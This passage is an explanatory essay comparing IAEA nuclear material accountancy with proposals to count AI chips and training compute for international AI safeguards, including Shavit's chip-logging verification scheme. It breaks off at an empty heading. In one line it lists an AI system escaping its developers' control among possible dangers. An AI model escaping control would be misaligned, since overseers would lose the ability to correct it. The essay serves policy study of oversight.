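# Fissile material accountancy and compute accounting as foundations for safeguards

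## What safeguards are, and what there is to count in AI

Nuclear safeguards are the measures inspectors use to check that a state keeps its promise not to divert nuclear technology to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, applies them in most of the world. Its main tool is material accountancy, in which plant operators measure and record the nuclear material that enters, leaves and stays in a defined area, and inspectors compare those records with the physical stock. The agency made its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway (IAEA, *IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements*, 1983).

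Several researchers have proposed that international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) could similarly be based on counting compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute accounting could mean tracking the specialised chips that supply this power, or the calculations that go into a particular model.

### Why a bomb programme needs fissile material

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Few materials can sustain this reaction. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) classes isotopes (variants of an element with different numbers of neutrons) as fissile if neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split them. The main examples are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Uranium-238, by far the most common form of uranium, splits only under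 fast neutrons and cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own in any quantity.

Almost no fissile material occurs naturally in usable form. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and plutonium occurs only in traces. A state that wants a bomb therefore has to make its material, and there are two established ways to do this.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by their slight difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched and treats it as direct-use material, meaning that a bomb-maker could use it without enriching it further, although weapon designers prefer enrichment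 above 90%.

The plutonium route begins in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. The plutonium is mixed with intensely radioactive fission products in the spent fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it chemically before it can be used in a weapon.

A weapon also requires design knowledge, precision engineering and conventional explosives, but none of these can replace the fissile material. Governments also learned early that knowledge is hard to contain. From the Second World War until 1955, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made it a crime to pass on nuclear technology. But by 1955 France was close to a weapon, and the policy gave way to exports under safeguards. Enrichment techniques stayed classified, yet by 1983 the IAEA counted ten or more countries that had acquired them.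 Controls on information had slowed the spread of nuclear technology but not stopped it, which left the material as the thing to monitor.

### What the IAEA promises

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five of its parties as nuclear-weapon states and requires each of the others to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors verify the declaration. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, including any it has failed to declare. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that all but ten states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, under the NPT or a regional treaty.

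Under the model agreement, the IAEA's objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make one explosive device. Diversion includes the removal of material "for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't need evidence of a bomb, or of a plan to build one, if material has gone missing without explanation. Detection is timely, in principle, if it comes before the state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that converting plutonium metal into a weapon component would take 7 to 10 days, while plutonium still inside spent fuel would take one to three months, so missing metal needs to be detected sooner.

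This objective does not include prevention. Inspectors have no power to seize material or close a plant. If inspectors cannot verify that a state has diverted nothing, the IAEA's Director General reports this to its Board of Governors, which may act without proof of diversion. The Board can call on the state to put matters right, report non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council, and suspend technical assistance. In 1983 the IAEA acknowledged that collective sanctions had a poor record, and expected more from the reactions of individual governments once warned. A state may also leave the treaty on three months' notice. Safeguards work against such a state only by making secret diversion unattractive, because it would risk early detection, and open withdrawal would itself alert everyone.

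Even within these limits, the IAEA claims only "credible" assurance, not absolute assurance. The strictest accounting also does not apply in every state. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, notes that the agency's conclusions for 2024 covered only the particular items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors had nothing to detect before India's 1974 nuclear test because it used no safeguarded material.

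### Chips, operations and models

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at the same time. AI chips developed from the graphics cards in gaming computers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, date the present era of AI to about 2010 to 2012, when researchers began to train their systems on graphics processors. A home computer might hold one graphics card, while a large training run uses thousands of more powerful chips, wired together into a cluster in a data centre. Analysts often measure stocks of AI chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that can perform roughly 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second at the precision common in AI work.

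The unit for that work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Multiplying 1.5 kilograms of apples by a price of 2.40 a kilogram takes one FLOP. Regulators have written rules for models that took 10^26 FLOP, and a person doing one operation a second would need about three billion billion years to do that many. FLOP measures an amount of calculation, like litres of water, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, like the flow from a tap.

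Training makes a model out of data. For a language model, the training program might take the words "she put the kettle on to make some", have the model predict the next word, and compare the prediction with the original text. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make "tea" more probable. Repeating these adjustments over an enormous body of text produces a system that can write, translate and program. Developers usually add further stages to make the model more useful, and anyone who counts training compute has to decide whether to include those stages.

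Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone types a question, chips run the model to compute an answer. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a popular service produces a great many of them. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already took up most of the world's AI compute, citing an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its own workload. That estimate dates from 2021 and covers one company, so it is only a rough guide.

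Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and once training ends they are stored in a file. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a large memory stick. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. Sastry and colleagues focus on compute because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, whereas a chip is a physical object in a particular place.

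### Two meanings of "compute accounting"

A chip inventory measures a stock by counting AI chips and recording their owners and locations. Training-compute accounting counts the FLOP used to train a particular model, which is work done over weeks or months.

Simple arithmetic connects them. Suppose a developer uses *N* chips, each able to perform *P* operations a second, for *t* seconds, and that on average the chips reach a fraction *u* of their top speed. The computation spent is then

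C = N × P × u × t

With 10,000 chips of the H100 class, 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and an assumed *u* of 40%, the total comes to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector with a perfect chip inventory knows *N* and *P*, and can calculate the most those chips could have done in the same 100 days, 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspector cannot tell from the inventory how much of that capacity was used, or for what. The owner might have trained one large model or ten small ones, answered customers' questions, or left the machines idle. An accurate account of one model's training gives the computation used for that model, but does not cover the other chips in the country or what they were doing.

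For a time, American policy covered both training runs and the hardware used for them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required reports on clusters in a single data centre that had fast internal connections and could exceed 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster could in theory reach the 10^26 threshold in about eleven and a half days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Proposals for international rules also treat training and hardware separately. Sastry and colleagues discuss both an international register of chips and the reporting of training compute by developers and cloud providers. Baker combines inspections of chip stocks with on-chip mechanisms that would help check compliance with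 rules on training.

The nuclear count has no such split, because a kilogram of plutonium is both a stock that inspectors can measure today and the substance that would go into the weapon. A chip is closer to the equipment that makes the dangerous thing. Use does not consume it, and it can be switched to another job within hours. The operations of a finished training run leave no substance to weigh, so an inspector who arrives afterwards depends on logs, devices installed beforehand or estimates.

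### Four tests for a count

In 1983 the IAEA listed the reasons governments had singled out nuclear material. It could be used in the most destructive weapon ever made. Inspectors could detect it easily and measure it accurately, unlike conventional explosives, poison gases or bacteria. In the early years it was also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries, so its production and movement were fairly easy to follow. With one addition, these reasons give four general tests. A regime can be based on counting something only if that thing is necessary for the danger, inspectors can measure it, its holders cannot easily hide it, and a given amount of it keeps a stable relation to the danger.

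Fissile material passes the test of necessity because physics requires it for any nuclear weapon. The test is harder even to state for AI, because the danger could be a cyber-attack, help with a biological weapon, or a system that escapes its developers' control, and these may not all require the same amount of computation. Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute, but accept that some specialised models could be dangerous even with little compute.

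Inspectors can work with imperfect measurements if the margin of error is known and small compared with the amount that matters. For example, some nuclear material always sticks in the pipes and filters of a processing plant, and the IAEA works with an estimate of how much. Chips are easier to count because they come in whole units, but an inspector cannot tell by looking at a chip how many operations it has performed.

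The nuclear system's weak point has been detecting secret facilities. Baker writes that inspections under its comprehensive agreements at first concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones; Iraq came close to a weapon while under inspection. Even an accurate count at declared sites could not reveal an undeclared one. Likewise, an accurate count of registered chips would not reveal a data centre missing from the register.

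Stability is an addition to the IAEA's list. It means that the amount needed to reach a given capability stays roughly constant. For nuclear material this hardly needed saying. The agency's working figure for the plutonium that could yield one explosive device was 8 kilograms in 1983 and still 8 kilograms in 2022. The figure stayed the same partly by convention, since the IAEA chose its figures on policy as well as technical grounds and knew that advanced weapon states could manage with less. But nobody had found a way to make a bomb with a thousandth of the material. There is no comparable guarantee for computation, because better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with fewer FLOP.

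A chip inventory and an account of training compute may meet the four conditions to different degrees. Chips are solid objects that an inspector can find and count, but their number is only loosely related to any particular danger. Training compute is a better indicator of what a model might be able to do, but it is much harder to observe. Whether either count, or both together, could support a safeguards regime as the count of fissile material has done depends on how far each can meet all four conditions.

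## How inspectors account for fissile material

Material accountancy works much like stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator of each plant keeps records of its material, a national authority passes them on to the IAEA, and inspectors check them against their own measurements.

### Dividing the plant and keeping the books

Before a new plant receives nuclear material, the state must send the IAEA a description of the building, the material's route through it and the operator's accounting procedures. Inspectors visit to confirm that the finished plant matches the description, and can return to check again for as long as the plant exists. The IAEA uses the description to divide the plant into material balance areas. In each area, the operator must be able to measure every transfer in or out and, when necessary, everything inside. A reprocessing plant might have one area for receiving and cutting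 up spent fuel, another for chemical separation and another for storing the plutonium. If a step involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a special area around it.

Some nuclear material comes as items that an operator can number and count, such as fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a power reactor. Other material is in bulk, as a liquid, gas or powder, and the operator has to weigh and sample it. These measurements always have some error, whereas a count of items is exact.

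For each area, the operator keeps accounting records of how much of each material is present, where it is, and every change, with plutonium recorded in grams. Shipping papers, weighing records and laboratory results support these entries. The operator also keeps records of how the plant ran, which inspectors can use as a second check on the accounts. For example, the heat a reactor has produced indicates how much plutonium should have formed in its fuel.

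The national authority uses these records to report to the IAEA the changes in each area, the stock found at each stocktaking, and the balance between them. Most transfers appear in both the sender's and the receiver's reports, and the IAEA matches the two. To hide an import, a state would therefore also need the exporting country to leave it out of its own report.

### Checking the stock

About once a year, the operator of each area takes a physical inventory to establish how much material is actually there. The resulting list gives the type, quantity, form and exact location of all the material in the area (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors arrive during the inventory or soon after it to check the list.

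Inspectors can measure material without opening its container. Each isotope gives off gamma rays of characteristic energies, so inspectors can identify what is inside by holding a detector against the container. Plutonium also releases neutrons in small bursts, and the rate of these bursts indicates how much plutonium is present. These quick tests will expose a dummy can, but they may miss one with slightly too little material in it. To detect small shortfalls, inspectors weigh the material and take a small sample for chemical analysis, usually at the IAEA's own laboratories.

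Inspectors rarely test everything. They choose a random sample large enough to give them a set chance of finding a diversion. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each declared to contain 2 kg of plutonium. To remove 8 kg, the state would have to replace the contents of four cans. If testing always reveals a can with replaced contents, inspectors need to test 87 cans for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four, and 11 for a 20% chance. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA gives 90% as the "high" detection probability and 20% as the "low" one.

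### The balance and why it is not zero

When the stocktaking is complete, the operator can close the balance for the period:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. The first three terms give the stock expected from the records, and the last is the stock the operator measured. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative one is an apparent gain.

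Where the material consists only of separate, countable items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result points to a mistake or possible diversion. In a plant that handles bulk material, the IAEA expects a non-zero MUF because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error, and the errors almost never cancel exactly. Material also sticks in the equipment, and some plutonium leaves in the waste, where it is hard to measure. An operator who reported a MUF of exactly zero year after year would give inspectors a reason to doubt the plant's records.

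A recent balance from Japan shows the usual size of these figures. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives the separated plutonium at the country's reprocessing sites as 3,784 kg at the start of 2025. During the year the sites recovered no new plutonium. They moved 1.0 kg to waste storage, took 0.9 kg back from it, and lost 0.5 kg to radioactive decay. The closing stock was 3,781 kg, and the MUF was a loss of 3.2 kg. These figures do not add up exactly because the stocks are rounded to whole kilograms. The country's fuel fabrication site, with 3,907 kg, had an apparent gain of 0.5 kg.

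The loss was less than 0.1% of the stock but 40% of the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one explosive device. In June 2026 the agency reported that it had found no sign of diversion in Japan in 2025. It based that conclusion only partly on the balance, because accountancy tests correctness (whether the declared figures are accurate). Inspectors also have to judge completeness (whether the state has declared everything), which requires information from outside the accounts.

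### How much, and how soon

The importance of a MUF depends on its size relative to the amount of material that would matter, which the IAEA measures in significant quantities. The IAEA pairs these quantities with timeliness goals, the times within which it aims to detect a sudden diversion. The table gives the quantities from the current glossary and the goals from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
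|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months in irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months in irradiated fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

Where marked in the table, the uranium figures are for uranium-235 only. In fuel enriched to 4%, 75 kg of uranium-235 is mixed with about 1,800 kg of other uranium. The 75 kg figure is higher than the one for highly enriched uranium because a bomb-maker would have to enrich the fuel further and would lose some of the uranium-235 in the process.

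The goals follow roughly from the time a state would need to turn each material into weapon components, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. The IAEA puts this at one to three weeks for plutonium oxide and similar compounds, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. It may accept longer goals in states where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The one-month goal was still in use in 2025, when the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of it and said that verification of its highly enriched uranium was overdue.

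### The smallest loss a balance can reveal

Large reprocessing plants are the hardest case for accountancy, because even a small percentage error amounts to a lot of plutonium. The IAEA expects an error of 1% when such a plant closes its plutonium balance, compared with 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 0.5% for making plutonium fuel. These figures are standard deviations, a measure of how widely results scatter around the true value. The agency set them in the 1970s from operating experience and considers them achievable in normal operation.

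To get the error in kilograms, inspectors multiply the percentage by the amount of material handled in the period. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the scale for which Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho, the standard deviation (σ) is

σ = 0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg

Inspectors then need a threshold above which they treat a MUF as an alarm. The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, this puts the threshold at 1.645σ, or 132 kg. A true loss of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to shrink the apparent loss as to enlarge it. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the true loss has to be another 1.645σ higher:

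smallest loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. Even with a lower required probability of detection, the smallest detectable loss is still well above one significant quantity. It is 234 kg at the agency's "high" setting of 90% and 64 kg at its "low" setting of 20%.

Closing the balance more often helps, because less material passes through the plant in each period:

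| Balance period | Plutonium handled | σ | Smallest loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 6% |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | 33% |
| 11 days | 241 kg | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 95% |

With a yearly material balance and a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors would have a 6% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. The operator would have to balance the plant every 11 days to reduce the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect to 8 kg. Better instruments alone could hardly achieve this, since a yearly balance would need a measurement error of about 0.03%.

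The monthly figure of 22 kg also looks more favourable than it is. Each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so when the twelve monthly balances are added, the stocks in between cancel out and the sum is the yearly balance. The monthly error can be 6.7 kg and the yearly error 80 kg only if the same error recurs in the same direction every month, as it would with a scale that always reads slightly low. A state that took 1 kg a month would stay far inside the monthly error, and its total of 12 kg after a year would be far inside the yearly error.

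If the errors were independent from month to month, they would partly cancel over the year. A yearly error of 80 kg would then imply a monthly error of about 23 kg, and the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect in a month would be 76 kg. Under either assumption, monthly balances are good at detecting the sudden removal of a large amount but poor at detecting slow theft. They are also harder to do well, because the operator has to account for solutions in the pipes and tanks of a running plant.

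Critics of the agency have made this argument for decades. In 1990 Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a paper on whether IAEA safeguards on bulk-handling plants were effective. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, calls Miller's paper seminal and warns the IAEA against pursuing its newer "integrated safeguards" at the expense of better accountancy. Integrated safeguards allow lighter inspection at some plants in states with a clean record.

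### Seals, cameras and running accounts

Because of these limits, the IAEA combines the material balance with containment and surveillance. Containment uses physical barriers, such as walls, tanks and sealed containers, to restrict where material can go. Inspectors put seals on lids, valves and doors so that nobody can open them without leaving a trace. For surveillance, the agency mostly uses cameras, which it installs itself, and it reviews the footage itself.

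These measures greatly reduce how much inspectors have to measure. If inspectors have measured a container of plutonium and sealed it, they can check the seal at the next visit and carry the earlier result forward. Similarly, a power reactor's core stays under seal while the plant operates, and some reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings. Inspectors examine the fuel the next time the operator opens the core.

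Seals and cameras also help against cheating that a balance would miss, such as borrowing plutonium from another plant to fill a gap during an inspection, or replacing fuel with dummies. A state could also falsify the books, overstating what left the plant so that the MUF looked normal. The operator's figures would then agree with each other but not with the inspectors' own measurements, so the IAEA tests the difference between the two sets of figures as well as the MUF. A state that did not falsify the books would have to hope that inspectors mistook the missing material for measurement error.

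If a seal is broken, someone has opened the container, and inspectors have to measure its contents again to find out whether anything is missing. They also can't quantify the protection that cameras provide, the way they can for a material balance. In a large plant, the case that nobody has removed 8 kg of plutonium therefore rests partly on judgement. Inspectors have to be confident that they know every route by which plutonium could leave and are watching all of them.

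Under near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps a continuous account of the material in each container and vessel, including the uncertainty of every measurement, and shares it with the IAEA almost as soon as it changes. Where the material inside a piece of equipment can't be measured, the operator estimates it by a documented method. Inspectors can then draw up balances without waiting for the yearly shutdown, and can look for a series of losses that are each too small to stand out. This helps them notice a sudden loss sooner, but does little about a measurement error that repeats in every period.

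When inspectors find an inconsistency, they ask the operator to explain it. Most inconsistencies have innocent causes, such as copying mistakes. If one involves a significant quantity or more, the IAEA classes it as a possible anomaly and has to resolve it before concluding that nothing has been diverted.

### Two shortfalls at Tokai

Plants at Tokai, on Japan's Pacific coast, have twice had to explain a large amount of missing plutonium. The Independent reported in *Japan's missing plutonium* (May 1994) that 70 kg was unaccounted for at a plant that made nuclear fuel. The Nuclear Control Institute, a non-proliferation group in Washington, wanted the plant shut until safeguards there were working again. According to the campaign group WISE, in *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), Japanese officials said the plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which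 workers handle the material. A spokesman said the plant's operator had never expected so much to stick there.

The larger case concerned the reprocessing plant at Tokai, which opened in 1977. In January 2003 Japan's science ministry announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than expected (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). Dawn gave the amount extracted as 6,890 kg, so the shortfall was about 3% of the expected total, or some 25 significant quantities. The expected total was an estimate of what the spent fuel should have yielded, so the gap could have come from a bad estimate or a real loss.

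The IAEA attributed the shortfall to the operator's wrong measurements of the plutonium that went into tanks of highly radioactive liquid waste. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said he remained confident that nobody had diverted material from the plant, according to *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (UN News). Japan and the agency had agreed in 1996 to take random samples from the tanks, and the IAEA expected the corrected amounts to match its own data. By April the ministry had found a calculation error and cut the shortfall to 59 kg, according to *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (The Japan Times, 2003).

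The remaining 59 kg was less than 1% of the plutonium that the plant had extracted from 1,003 tons of spent fuel, which is a normal error by the IAEA's standard for reprocessing plants. It was also more than seven significant quantities. No one has shown that any plutonium left Tokai, but the balance alone could not have ruled it out. ElBaradei's confidence had to rest on other evidence, including the agency's measurements and more than 25 years of inspections.

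### The dispute over the thresholds

Some critics of the IAEA argue that its significant quantities are too high because a competent state could make a weapon with less material, and so could divert enough for a bomb without reaching the amount that inspectors are trying to detect. The agency replies that a significant quantity differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for the material that a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in converting and shaping it, so someone who diverted 8 kg of plutonium would end up with less than that in a weapon.

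Critics have a fair point about the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity. The definition, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making an explosive device "cannot be excluded", sounds like a minimum, but advanced weapon states can build a device with less. The figures therefore make more sense as planning targets for a state building its first weapon. The IAEA uses them mainly to decide how often to inspect and how much to measure.

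Lowering the significant quantities would require more testing in a store of sealed cans. If the significant quantity for plutonium were 4 kg, a state would have to tamper with only two of the 200 cans in the earlier example, and inspectors would need to test 137 cans instead of 87 for the same 90% chance of detecting the tampering. In a large reprocessing plant, the change would make little difference because inspectors there already cannot reliably detect a loss of 8 kg from the yearly balance.

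Critics also object that the IAEA applies its goals plant by plant, or even area by area, so a state could take a little less than a significant quantity from each of several places. The agency's newer practice of planning inspections for a state as a whole partly meets this objection.

The timeliness goals have a similar weakness. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium oxide into weapon components in one to three weeks, but its goal for detecting the oxide's removal is one month. An inspection could take place on schedule and still come too late. The estimate assumes the state has already built and tested the other parts of a weapon. Safeguards would give little or no warning in that case, but the delay matters less if the state still has that work to do.

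### The scale of the work

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. It said the amount of material under safeguards was still growing. It applied safeguards in 190 states and drew conclusions for 175 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The other 15 still have an early version of the small quantities protocol, an arrangement for states with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA has complained that under this version a state does not have to send an initial report on all its nuclear material, and the agency cannot exercise its right to verify. The agency therefore has no opening stock with which to start a balance for these states.

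Japan's Cabinet Office reported 9.9 tonnes of separated plutonium in the country at the end of 2025 and another 201 tonnes in spent fuel, together about 26,000 significant quantities. Most of it is in fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count, and only the separated plutonium poses the measurement problems of a plant like Tokai. Britain and France held more separated plutonium at the end of 2024 (140.9 and 113.7 tonnes), but they are nuclear-weapon states, where safeguards cover only selected facilities.

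## The case for building safeguards on compute

AI chips, like fuel assemblies, are separate items that an inspector can count. Researchers who want to base AI safeguards on compute cite this advantage and add that chips are hard to make and hard to hide in large numbers.

### Four properties of compute

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could try to regulate any of these inputs. Sastry and colleagues compare the four on detectability (whether outsiders can detect the input), excludability (whether its holder can keep others from using it), quantifiability (whether regulators can measure it) and supply chain concentration (how few suppliers it comes from). They rate compute "high" on all four properties and no other input "high" on any.

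Large clusters are detectable mainly because they use so much power. Amazon's cloud business had announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling or networking. Such a cluster sits in an industrial building that can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its owner needs permits and a large power connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023, far fewer than the roughly 1,300 sites where the IAEA works. But finding a large data centre doesn't establish that it holds an AI cluster, because most held ordinary computers and look much the same from a satellite. A determined state could also put a cluster underground or inside another industrial site.

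Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object with a limited speed. While one person is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it. Anyone who wants to use it must own it or rent it from the owner, who can disconnect them. Nobody has that control over data or algorithms once they are published. In the 1970s the United States government tried to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption, and failed.

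Sastry and colleagues' case that compute is quantifiable supports a chip inventory more firmly than it supports training-compute accounting. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections to judge their quality. But Sastry and colleagues accept that the methods for measuring the compute used to train a particular model were not yet fully standardised.

The supply chain has the fewest suppliers at its most advanced steps. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and were made only by the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia held more than 90% of the market for designing data centre graphics processors. A competitor could not catch up quickly, since the lithography machines alone had taken decades and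 billions of dollars to develop.

The regime could also leave most computing alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and a far smaller share of all chips. Renting enough cloud computing for 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million in 2024, which is beyond the means of nearly all individuals and most universities. Nuclear inspectors can likewise ignore nearly all of a country's industry and concentrate on the few plants that handle nuclear material.

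These properties make compute convenient to regulate, but they do not show that dangerous AI needs a lot of it. Sastry and colleagues base that claim on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add compute, data and weights. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months. The compute a dollar could buy took two years or more to double, so developers were spending far more on each generation of models. They would probably not have done so if they could have achieved the same results more cheaply.

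There is good evidence that compute has mattered for the most capable general models. The evidence about any particular danger is weaker, because scaling laws predict average error better than they predict when a model will acquire a given skill. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reproduce older capabilities, but Sastry and colleagues argue that the most advanced models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as adding more keeps improving the models.

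### Chips as centrifuges

An appendix to the same paper compares compute with uranium. Mining and milling turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that are below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor, and their products have both civilian and harmful uses.

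This version of the analogy puts the chip in the place of uranium, and Sastry and colleagues correct it in a note. Uranium is the material that an enrichment plant processes, whereas a chip is the place where processing happens. The material that passes through it is data. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. The comparison then extends to the work done and to the product:

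| Uranium enrichment | AI training |
|---|---|
| Uranium feed | Training data |
| Centrifuge | AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| Separative work | FLOP |
| Enriched uranium | Trained model |

Separative work is the engineers' measure of enrichment. It depends on how much uranium a plant processes and how far the plant raises the share of uranium-235. A centrifuge has a rated output of separative work per year, just as a chip has a rated number of operations per second, so the formula has the same form as the one for training compute:

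enrichment work = centrifuges × output of each × time

A plant has to do about 5,400 units of separative work to turn natural uranium into one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90%, if it leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste. With 1,000 centrifuges that each do 5 units a year, this would take about 13 months. Analysts call the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon its breakout time.

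The same calculation works for a training run. A developer with 10,000 H100-class chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. With 100,000 chips it would need 29 days. So even if inspectors could not see what the chips were doing, they could use an accurate chip inventory to estimate how soon a secret run of a given size could finish. They could then use this estimate to decide how often to visit, much as the IAEA uses its estimates of conversion times to set timeliness goals.

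Nuclear monitoring also provides a precedent for counting equipment. Routine accountancy tracks uranium, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran extended monitoring to the places where Iran made and stored centrifuges. Baker reports that the methods agreed for these extra sites included counting and numbering items. An inventory of AI chips would resemble that part of the deal more than it would resemble plutonium accounting.

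The analogy between enriching uranium and training a model is weakest when it comes to their products. A state with a stock of low-enriched uranium has a shorter breakout time because much of the enrichment is already done, and a developer that starts from an existing model has a similar head start. But a developer can copy a model's weights, while a state has to produce or acquire every kilogram of enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues say that the release of weights has no obvious nuclear parallel and could seriously threaten a regime based on compute.

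They also note that a capable model has many more uses than enriched uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with radiation detectors, and inspectors cannot use radiation to identify them through the wall of a container, as they can with plutonium. Governments built the nuclear system over decades, largely in response to crises, and its rules still vary from state to state.

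On supply, however, the comparison favours compute. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, controls dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Sastry and colleagues cite between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of these goods, while some steps in AI chip production have only one manufacturer. If inspectors had access to those few companies, they could record each new chip before it reached its first owner, whereas the IAEA must start from a state's own declaration of the nuclear material it holds.

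This advantage could shrink. Sastry and colleagues expect a separate supply chain to be very difficult to build, but warn that cutting countries off from advanced chips gives them a reason to try. A regime that relied on one or two companies would need those companies to keep their lead, or access to their successors.

### Verifying a training run

In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way for inspectors to check whether developers were obeying rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme is meant to give governments high confidence that nobody is using a large number of AI chips to break an agreed rule. It would leave consumer devices alone and keep developers' models, data and training settings confidential.

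The scheme starts with the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors could later retrieve these snapshots and examine them as a trace of the run.

Developers would also keep a transcript of each training run, because a snapshot of the weights alone would not show whether the training had followed the rules. The transcript would contain enough information to prove how the run had produced those weights, and inspectors could check whether it described permitted training. A snapshot that the developer could not match to any transcript would suggest an undeclared run.

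Finally, governments would monitor the chip supply chain and keep a directory of who owned which chips, so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. Inspectors would choose chips at random from the directory and ask their owners to show them, treating any missing chip as a warning sign.

Random sampling suits this task because large training runs use many chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and has used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If each of those 10,000 chips has kept a snapshot from the run, inspectors need to examine 22 chips to have a 90% chance of finding at least one snapshot. If the run used 1,000 chips, they need to examine about 230. The sample size depends almost entirely on the share of chips used in the forbidden run, so inspectors would not have to examine more chips at a larger company if that share were the same.

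The calculation assumes reliable logs and a complete directory, neither of which existed in 2023. Chip makers would have to add the logging function and protect it from the chip's owner. Researchers would also have to find a way to prove, without exposing commercial secrets, that a transcript describes the training that produced a set of weights. Shavit presents this as a new version of proof of learning, an existing research problem. Later proposals add layers of checks in case one fails.

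### A treaty for counting chips

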